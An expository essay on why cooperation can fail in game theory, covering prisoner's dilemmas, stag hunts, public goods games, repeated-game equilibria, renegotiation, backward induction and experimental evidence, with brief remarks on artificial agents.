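# When Cooperation Fails in Game Theory and What the Failures Imply for Artificial Agents

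## What does it mean to derive cooperation from a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. To derive cooperation from a game is to start with only the players, their options and how much each player wants each outcome, and then to show that they will make the choice that is better for all if all make it. The derivation assumes that nobody outside the game enforces promises. If someone did, the players could sign a contract, and there would be little to derive. The branch of game theory that does without enforcement is called noncooperative game theory, even though it is the branch that tries to explain cooperation between selfish players. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research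 agenda on AI systems that have to deal with one another, explains this terminology in a footnote and calls it confusing.

Formally, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*). The number represents everything the player cares about in that outcome, so players need not be selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000. If one cleans streets while the other spends on the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund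 does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does, so both will clean streets, though both would prefer that they both spend on the climate.

### One prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The charities are in a prisoner's dilemma, the game that most discussions of cooperation start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve moderately long sentences, and if both stay silent, both serve token sentences. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both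 confess than if both stay silent.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, paid New York University undergraduates to play the following version at $0.006 per point. Each cell lists the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

R, the payoff when both players cooperate, was 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. In the standard notation, the other payoffs were T = 50, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; P = 25, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 12, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many writers add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Here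 T + S is 62 and 2R is 64, 80 or 96, so the game with R = 32 only just meets the added condition.

When R = 40, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, which means that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player can work this out from their own payoffs alone, without knowing what the other wants or how the other thinks, so more intelligence on either side does not help them cooperate.

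Game theorists usually use the Nash equilibrium to predict play in games where no strategy is dominant. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it as a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In this matrix, either player gains by switching from mutual cooperation to defection (50 instead of 40). When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains by switching (25 instead of 12). A player who switches from mutual defection drops from 25 to 12, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players don't randomise. Randomising adds no others, because if the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting earns q(50 − R) + 13(1 − q) points more than cooperating, which is positive for every q with any of the three values of R.

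This is a dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each player 7 more points when R is 32, 15 more when it is 40, and 23 more when it is 48. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Of the four outcomes, only mutual defection allows such an improvement.

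### Two numbers in place of four

Comparing one prisoner's dilemma with another is awkward while each has its own units. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments, therefore subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection then pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1, and two numbers describe what is left:

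g = (T − R) / (R − P), the gain from defecting on a cooperator

ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector

A lone defector gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −ℓ. For the running example the arithmetic gives:

| R | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 | 13/7 ≈ 1.86 |
| 40 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 | 13/15 ≈ 0.87 |
| 48 | 2/23 ≈ 0.09 | 13/23 ≈ 0.57 |

The loss ℓ falls as R rises, even though P − S stays at 13 points, because ℓ is measured in units of the gain from mutual cooperation, and that gain has grown. The survey tested whether real people respond to the raw points rather than the ratios. It pooled data from 15 papers and found that the scale and starting level of the payoffs had no statistically significant effect on cooperation in the repeated games studied.

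The incentives in these three games are very different. With R = 32, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 18 extra points and the cooperator loses 20. With R = 48, the defector gains 2 extra points and the cooperator loses 36. Yet defection is dominant in a single play of all three games, because dominance requires only that g and ℓ are above zero. The sizes of g and ℓ start to matter once something is added to the single play.

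A slight conflict of interest can do great damage. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10 instead, so 7 and 7 is not an equilibrium. The same incentive to undercut exists at every tie above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. The agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the quality at stake. Economists call this game the traveler's dilemma.

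### The stag hunt: cooperation as a risk

Cooperation can fail even without a temptation to defect. Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while a hare runs past that any of them could catch alone. In the two-person version in Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. Each does best by matching the other, since hunting stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the other hunts stag, and hunting hare yields 3 rather than 0 if the other hunts hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first.

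The obstacle is doubt about what the other hunter will do. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other does the same and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff exceeds the certain 3 from hunting hare only if the other hunts stag with probability above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from hunting stag and so hunts hare. This makes hunting hare risk dominant. Skyrms concludes only that rational hunters "need a measure of trust" to succeed, which the payoffs alone do not supply, not that they must fail.

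Two stag hunters who agreed to hunt the stag and believed each other would have no reason to break the agreement. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player would still gain by defecting, even if certain that the other would cooperate.

### More than two players

With many players the standard model is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per period, to keep or to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever had contributed it. If cᵢ is the contribution of player i, that player earns

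20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy. Each player earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and a lone full contributor among three free riders earns 8. Ranked from highest to lowest, these payoffs correspond to T, R, P and S. For n players and a return of a per token, the general condition is 0 < a < 1 < na, where a < 1 means that contributors lose on each token they give and na > 1 means that the group gains. Over ten periods in which Fehr and Gächter's subjects had no means of punishing free riders, contributions fell towards the predicted zero. In the last period, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects contributed nothing, and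 the rest gave little.

Some group tasks look like this game but are closer to a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 25 voters who all favour the same proposal but find voting a nuisance. The proposal needs 13 votes, so voting is worth the trouble for any one person only if exactly 12 others vote. Nobody voting is an equilibrium, and so is exactly 13 people voting. Group members face a temptation to free-ride when the benefit grows with every contribution, and doubt about whether enough others will contribute when the benefit arrives only at a threshold.

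### Four families of argument and three ways to fail

Since self-interested players defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, any argument that they will cooperate needs a further assumption. There are four main kinds of argument. The argument from repetition is that players who meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. The folk theorem shows how much cooperation they can sustain this way if they care enough about the future. The argument from transparency is that players who can read each other's intentions or program code can make their cooperation depend on what they read. The argument from matching reasoning is that a player facing a close copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and should therefore choose as if for both. The argument from learning and selection is that trial and error, imitation or evolution will lead a population to cooperate, whether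 or not anyone in it reasons about the game.

All four families keep the payoffs 50, R, 25 and 12 unchanged. Repetition adds rounds, and transparency lets players choose a program or a conditional plan instead of a move. The argument from matching reasoning keeps the game as it is and is an objection to the step from dominance to defection. The fourth family concerns where a process of adjustment ends up rather than what a player should choose. Each family can fail in three ways.

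Cooperation may not be an equilibrium. It isn't one in the single prisoner's dilemma, and repeating the game doesn't always make it one. Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects play six versions of the repeated game, combining three values of R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4 that another round would follow. In the version with R = 32 and probability 1/2, defection is still the only equilibrium action, because the expected future gains from cooperating are too small to outweigh the 18 extra points a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. This kind of failure is the easiest to diagnose because it can be calculated from the payoffs and the rules.

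Cooperation may also be one equilibrium among several, with nothing to make the players choose it. In the other five versions of that experiment, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but defection always is. Skyrms gives a small example of how this happens. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a probability of 0.6 that each round leads to another. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Over the expected length of the game, two trigger players earn 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. If a defector meets a trigger player, the defector earns 7 and the trigger player 4. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperating is risky. Against an opponent equally likely to play either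 strategy, always defecting earns 6 on average and the trigger strategy earns 5.75.

This problem is easy to overlook because a proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists reads like a prediction of cooperation. Wolitzky tells students that analysts sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when there is one. But Nash already noted that, outside two-person zero-sum games, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, and the players may not even settle on the same equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that if each player follows the equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

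Finally, the agents may never reach an equilibrium. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, but his proof doesn't show how players would find it. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell call a process of adjustment uncoupled if the way each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Such a process may still reach an equilibrium in a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple learners readily reach one, but they tend not to reach a cooperative one. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended in mutual defection although cooperative equilibria existed, both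 in repeated games and in games between programs that can read each other. For agents that learn, then, the question of which equilibrium they reach is hard to separate from the question of how they reach it.

Players' failure to reach an equilibrium can also favour cooperation. In Flood and Dresher's game of exactly one hundred rounds, the equilibrium strategy was to defect throughout, but their two colleagues did not follow it. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, thought this unsurprising, since people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

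## How much must players value the future, and what if they know when it ends?

Flood and Dresher's two colleagues knew that their game would end after a hundred rounds. The argument from repetition is simpler when players never know that a round is the last. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ. The players then expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is two if δ is 1/2 and four if it is 3/4. δ can also represent impatience. A player who values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now weighs the future the same way as a player who has a 0.9 chance of reaching the next round. Economists call δ the discount factor in either case. When players are both impatient and uncertain, the two factors multiply. For example, a player with patience 0.9 in a relationship that survives each round with probability 0.8 has an effective δ of 0.72.

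### The grim trigger condition

Let both players use the grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, and take the running example with R = 40. A player who keeps cooperating earns 40 in every round, which is worth 40/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 50 once. From then on the opponent defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each later round pays 25. Defecting is therefore worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, cooperation is at least as good when

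40 ≥ 50(1 − δ) + 25δ,

which gives δ ≥ 10/25 = 0.40. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

| R | Gain from defecting once (T − R) | Loss in each later round (R − P) | Lowest δ | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 | 7 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 15 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 48 | 2 | 23 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

With R = 48, cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the players will probably never meet again. Waiting before defecting doesn't change the calculation, because players who have cooperated so far face the same future in every round. The threat to defect forever is also credible. Once both players defect in every round, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone, so the pair of grim triggers is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. No other strategy can sustain constant cooperation at a lower δ, because a player can always secure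 at least 25 per round by defecting, and the grim trigger already holds a defector to 25.

The condition does not include S = 12, the payoff for cooperating alone, because it assumes each player is certain that the other uses the grim trigger. Players who lack this certainty also have to worry about S.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the formula with two prisoner's dilemmas that had similar payoffs. T was 100 and S was 10 in both, while R and P were 65 and 35 in the first game and 75 and 45 in the second. The lowest δ that can sustain cooperation is 35/65 ≈ 0.54 in the first game and 25/55 ≈ 0.45 in the second, and Dal Bó set the continuation probability between them, at 1/2. Against a grim-trigger opponent, a player expects 130 points from cooperating and 135 from defecting in the first game, and 150 and 145 in the second. Both players cooperated in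 3 percent of rounds in the first game and 19 percent in the second.

A more specific prediction, about turn-taking, did less well. In the first game, players with δ = 1/2 can still sustain taking turns defecting, because the player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 80 points from going along and 70 from refusing. In the second game, refusing is worth 90, so players should not be able to sustain turn-taking. But rounds with exactly one cooperator were almost equally common in the two games, at 29 and 26 percent.

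People also need practice before the value of the future affects their choices much. In the 15 papers that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, 34 percent of subjects cooperated in the opening round of their first repeated game when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 51 percent when it was high enough. By the seventh repeated game, the figures were 14 and 49 percent, so experience mainly reduced cooperation where it could not be an equilibrium. The need for practice helps explain why experiments of the 1970s and 1980s, in which each person played only one repeated game per condition, found weak effects. For the payoffs in one of those experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing δ from 0.105 to 0.895 raises opening-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent among beginners, but from 20 to 81 percent among people playing their fifteenth repeated game. Even when δ is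 high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, about half of experienced subjects defect in the opening round, so the equilibrium condition predicts where cooperation fails much better than where it succeeds.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of many arrangements that patient players can sustain. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so the result became known as the folk theorem. The theorem relies on two definitions. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it as an average over outcomes of the stage game, for instance by alternating between two outcomes. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player makes the best reply to whatever they do. In the running example it is 25, because the opponent does the most harm by defecting and the best reply to defection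 yields 25.

Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They follow the arrangement until somebody deviates, then play that equilibrium from then on. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minmax payoff, with a further condition when there are more than two players. Both theorems apply when players observe each other's past moves without error.

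The theorem covers some very unequal bargains. With R = 40, if one player always cooperates while the other defects in every second round, the exploiter averages 45 points and the victim 26. Because mutual defection would give the victim only 25, a sufficiently patient victim will accept this arrangement. How much patience is sufficient varies widely between outcomes of the same game. If any departure leads to permanent mutual defection, the victim needs a δ of about 0.94, compared with 0.40 for ordinary mutual cooperation.

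In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the harshest punishment, so Friedman's theorem is enough. In other games the harshest punishment also hurts the punisher, who then needs a reason to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which two players each choose C or D. Both get 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If they differ, the one choosing C gets 0 and the other gets −2. C is the dominant choice and there is no dilemma. But each player's minmax payoff is 0, so the folk theorem also covers arrangements in which both choose D in almost half the rounds and average only slightly more than 0.

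Suppose one of them chooses C when the arrangement requires D. The other can hold the offender to 0 by choosing D, but loses 2 each round. The punisher will accept this loss only under threat of a longer punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with a still longer one. If players did not discount the future at all, the punishments could grow forever. For any δ below 1, distant rounds count for too little, so at some point lengthening the punishment no longer provides a sufficient threat. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both choose D for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the arrangement. Anyone who departs from this restarts the count and postpones the return, so the punishment never needs to become more severe.

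The same game shows that repetition can leave both players worse off. Each gets a payoff of 1 when they play once, but the repeated game has equilibria in which both average close to 0 because each would punish the other for trying to do better.

With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that holds every player to their minmax payoff at once, and the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, each of three players picks one of two options. All three get 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise, so their payoffs are always equal. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet the players average at least 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient they are.

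To see why, let each player pick the first option with some probability. Two of the three probabilities must be both at least 1/2 or both at most 1/2, so the third player can match those two players with a chance of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. The third player can then get at least 1/4 now and a future worth at least a. An equilibrium must pay at least as much as deviating, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which gives a ≥ 1/4. The usual remedy is to reward the two punishers afterwards, but here that would also reward the offender.

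Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume, for three or more players, that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The group can then keep an offender's payoff low for a while and afterwards give a small bonus to everyone else. Sustaining mutual cooperation in a social dilemma usually doesn't require this assumption. If everyone reverts to defection, the group doesn't have to single out the offender or reward players for joining in, because defecting is each player's best reply anyway.

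### Would players go back on a punishment that hurts both?

Reverting to defection hurts the innocent player as well as the defector. Suppose one of two grim-trigger players defects, and they can talk before the next round. Both face 25 points per round for the rest of the game when they could have 40, so the injured player might well propose to overlook the defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the usual theory is inconsistent because it assumes that players can agree on a good equilibrium at the start, but that after a defection they will stay in a bad one that neither wants. If both expect forgiveness, the threat of permanent defection deters neither of them and can no longer sustain cooperation.

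They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if, after any history, its continuation is never worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because each player gets 25 during punishment but 40 during cooperation. Constant defection passes trivially because it has only one continuation.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives if the players change the punishment. Let the offender do penance by cooperating for one round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. An offender who refuses has to do the penance in the next round instead. With R = 40, the injured player earns 50 in the penance round instead of 40, and so has no reason to waive it. The offender earns 12. Two conditions remain:

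- A player tempted to defect gains 10 points now and loses 28 in the next round (12 instead of 40), so δ must be at least 10/28 ≈ 0.36.
- An offender tempted to refuse the penance gains 13 points now (25 instead of 12) and also loses 28 in the next round, so δ must be at least 13/28 ≈ 0.46.

This penance needs slightly more patience than the grim trigger, with δ at 0.46 instead of 0.40. In Farrell and Maskin's example, with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, both punishments work from δ = 1/3. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed more generally that if players are patient enough, every outcome that the folk theorem allows in this game passes the test. In a companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with correcting their earlier claim that renegotiation rules out cooperation in this game.

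Players can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because one can gain from the other's punishment. This is harder in price competition. If two firms share a market and one punishes the other while still charging a profitable price, the offender can slightly undercut that price and take the customers. In Farrell and Maskin's version of this game, the firms can sustain full collusion only if each gets almost a third of the joint profit. If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, a ninth is enough.

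A variant of stone-scissors-paper is the extreme case. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both players 0. Random play earns each player 1/3 on average, while taking turns at winning would earn each 1/2. The offender can always earn at least as much as the punisher, however the punisher plays. Farrell and Maskin use this to show that every continuation of a renegotiation-proof equilibrium must give the two players equal payoffs. If two continuations had different payoffs, one would be worse for both players, which renegotiation-proofness rules out. All continuations must therefore be equally good, which leaves no way to punish and limits each player to 1/3.

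Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general sufficient condition and repaired the proof by slightly strengthening the condition. The penance above doesn't depend on that proof, since the two inequalities establish it directly. The definition is also open to dispute. An equilibrium can pass the weak test and still be worse for both players than another that passes. Farrell and Maskin's stricter test excludes such equilibria, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

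### Reasoning back from a known last round

All of these threats depend on there always being a later round in which to carry them out. Suppose the players in the running example, with R = 40, know they will play exactly four rounds.

Round 4 is the last, so it is a single prisoner's dilemma and both players defect, whatever happened earlier. Because both know this, cooperating in round 3 can't earn cooperation or prevent punishment in round 4. Defecting in round 3 therefore yields 50 instead of 40 if the other player cooperates, or 25 instead of 12 if the other defects, with no later loss. The same reasoning then applies to round 2 and then to round 1, so both players defect throughout. This argument is called backward induction, and it works the same way for a hundred rounds or a million.

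Patience and generous rewards can't sustain cooperation when both players know of a round that the game cannot go past. With R = 48, each player earns 4,800 points from a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation and 2,500 from a hundred rounds of mutual defection, yet a 2-point temptation to defect in the last round is enough to start the unraveling. A game that continues with probability 0.99 after each round also lasts a hundred rounds on average, but players can easily sustain cooperation in it because no round is known to be the last. If that game is capped at 10,000 rounds, the argument for defecting starts at round 10,000 and runs back to the first round.

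The argument requires players to be sure of each other's reasoning as well as selfish. To defect in round 1 for the reason given, a player must be sure that the other will defect in round 2 whatever happens. This means being sure that the other has also reasoned about rounds 3 and 4, and expects the first player to have done the same. Each extra round adds another layer of these beliefs.

### Three ways to stop the unraveling

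Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last, if the stage game has several equilibria. Suppose we add a third move, "quit", to the running example with R = 40. If both players quit, each gets 5. If only one quits, both get 0. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is mutual quitting, since a player who expects the other to quit gets 5 by quitting and 0 otherwise. In a two-round game, the players can now agree to cooperate in the first round, then to defect in the second if both cooperated and to quit if either did not. A player who defects in the first round gains 10 points there but loses 20 in the second. Neither player gains by deviating in the second round either, because the reward (mutual defection) and the punishment (mutual quitting) are both equilibria.

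The plan is open to the renegotiation objection, though, because after a defection both players would rather defect in the last round and get 25 than quit and get 5. The method also doesn't work in the plain prisoner's dilemma, because the last round has only one equilibrium.

In 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson kept the prisoner's dilemma and the known ending but dropped the assumption that each player is certain what the other is like. If there is a small chance that the opponent is a conditional cooperator, who follows something like the grim trigger to the end, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate early. Defecting would end a profitable relationship with a conditional cooperator. It would also reveal the defector as selfish, and by backward induction both players would then defect in every remaining round.

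Fudenberg and Maskin give a simple version from which one can calculate how small the chance may be. Say that each player, with probability ε, is a conditional cooperator, and that v rounds remain. A selfish player who defects now gets at most 50, followed by 25 in each of the other v − 1 rounds. A selfish player who follows the grim trigger gets 40 in all v rounds if the opponent is a conditional cooperator. If not, the worst that can happen is 12 now and 25 from then on. Cooperating is sure to be better if

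ε × 40v + (1 − ε) × [12 + 25(v − 1)] > 50 + 25(v − 1).

This holds whenever at least 50 rounds remain for ε = 0.05, and whenever at least 253 remain for ε = 0.01, regardless of the game's total length. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 5 percent chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is therefore enough to sustain cooperation for at least the first 951 rounds.

The outcome depends heavily on which kind of unusual opponent players think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games, a suitably chosen kind can support approximately any payoffs the folk theorem allows, however small the probability of meeting it. A little doubt about the other player therefore removes the proof that cooperation must fail, but we can predict cooperation only if players suspect the right kind of opponent. Still, it is easier to suspect that a stranger cooperates conditionally than that they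 behave in most of the other unusual ways.

Radner proposed a third explanation in 1986, which assumes only that players are content with a payoff close to the best possible one. In a hundred rounds with R = 40, two players who cooperate to the end earn 4,000 points each. The best reply, defecting only in the last round, earns 4,010.

### What people do when they know the end

Dal Bó compared games with random and fixed endings that had the same expected number of rounds, to separate the effect of a known ending from that of length. In some sessions, a subject publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, and the chance of continuing was 1/2 or 3/4. In others, everyone knew the game would last two or four rounds. The 390 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two met in more than one repeated game. The table shows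 the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each condition.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Fixed, four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, δ = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |

Subjects with a fixed ending cooperated less even in the opening round, when subjects under both rules expected the same number of further rounds. By the last round of the four-round games, cooperation had fallen to the level of games played only once, 9 to 10 percent. Both results fit the theory, but it does not explain why 35 percent of subjects cooperated at the start of a four-round game. Such cooperation did become less common with practice. Over all four rounds, the cooperation rate fell from 32 percent in the subjects' first four-round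 game to 21 percent in their tenth.

Other comparisons of random and fixed endings are less clear. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Lugovskyy and colleagues found that contributions to a public good were no higher under random endings than under fixed ones, though they fell more steeply during a game when the ending was fixed. Normann and Wallace found no difference in average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but their subjects played only one repeated game and had no chance to learn.

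Researchers long disagreed about whether experience leads people towards backward induction. Selten and Stoecker saw subjects start defecting earlier as they played more games. Andreoni and Miller saw the reverse in ten-round games: the first defection came, on average, in round 1.5 of the subjects' first game and round 5.5 of their last. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, then ran their own, in which New York University students played 20 or 30 repeated games against changing partners.

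All their games paid 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator got 5 (g = 3, ℓ = 2.83). In the "easy" version, the defector got 63 and the cooperator got 22 (g = 1, ℓ = 1.42). Players played each version in both four-round and eight-round games.

For each combination, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be that the other uses the grim trigger before using it is as good as always defecting. Let p be the probability that the other uses it and H the number of rounds. Using the grim trigger earns H against another grim trigger and −ℓ against constant defection, while always defecting earns 1 + g and 0. The two are equally good when pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), which gives

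p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

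People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because these offer more rounds of reward for the same initial risk. Many researchers had supposed the reason was that people cannot reason back through so many rounds, and Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs to test this. The difficult eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction as the easy four-round game but needs the same 41 percent confidence. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two.

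They also found out why earlier studies had disagreed. With practice, people in every experiment moved towards threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to some round as long as the other player does, and defects from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 57 percent in the first repeated game to 89 percent in the last. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and once they settle on a threshold they stop defecting early, which makes the average first defection later. But the best reply to someone who starts defecting in round 7 is to start in round 6, and as players learn this, the first defection moves earlier. In the easy eight-round game the two effects cancelled out, and the average first defection stayed at round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment. Among pairs who got past the first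 round, though, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten games played.

Players thus do arrive at backward induction, but they learn it slowly from the end of the game instead of calculating it before the start. To estimate how far this learning would go, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand repeated games. Cooperation quickly fell below 10 percent in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after many games, though it was still falling slightly. Fifth-round cooperation in that version had dropped to 9 percent by the thousandth game. The researchers could not rule out that cooperation would eventually settle at some level above zero.

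The simulations also bear on how Kreps and colleagues and Radner explained cooperation before a known ending. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulated population sped up the unraveling only a little, so a few devoted conditional cooperators, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues, cannot be the main reason cooperation unravels slowly. Radner's explanation fits the results better, because people who defected somewhat too late in the easy eight-round game lost very little and so had little to learn from. When Embrey and colleagues gave the simulated players of that game the difficult payoffs but kept their initial beliefs and ways of learning the same, cooperation fell below 10 percent within fifty games.

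## What if players see each other's actions imperfectly?

All the threats in a repeated game depend on players finding out whether the other has defected, but often they can't be sure. When a cartel member loses customers, a rival may have secretly cut prices, or demand may have fallen. Players must therefore act on signals, meaning possibly misleading evidence about past actions. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, as when competing firms all observe the market price. Under private monitoring, each player sees their own signal, as when each firm knows only its own sales. Public monitoring is much easier to analyse because players who share the evidence can agree on when a punishment should begin.

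### A shared signal that is sometimes wrong

In Wolitzky's example of a partnership, two partners each choose in every round whether to work or shirk. On average, each earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk, and if only one works, the shirker earns 3 and the worker earns −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1/2. Neither partner sees what the other did, but both see whether their joint project succeeded. It succeeds with probability p if both worked, with a lower probability q if only one did, and with a still lower probability if neither did. A partner's actual earnings in a round depend only on their own choice and on whether the project succeeded, so a partner can't learn anything more about the other's choice from their earnings.

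Suppose both partners use the grim trigger on this signal: they work until the project first fails and shirk ever after. Let v be the average payoff per round. The partners get 2 in the first round, and with probability p they face the same prospects again, so

v = 2(1 − δ) + δpv.

A partner who shirks once gets 3 now but lowers the chance of continuing to q, which is worth 3(1 − δ) + δqv. Working is at least as good when

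δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1.

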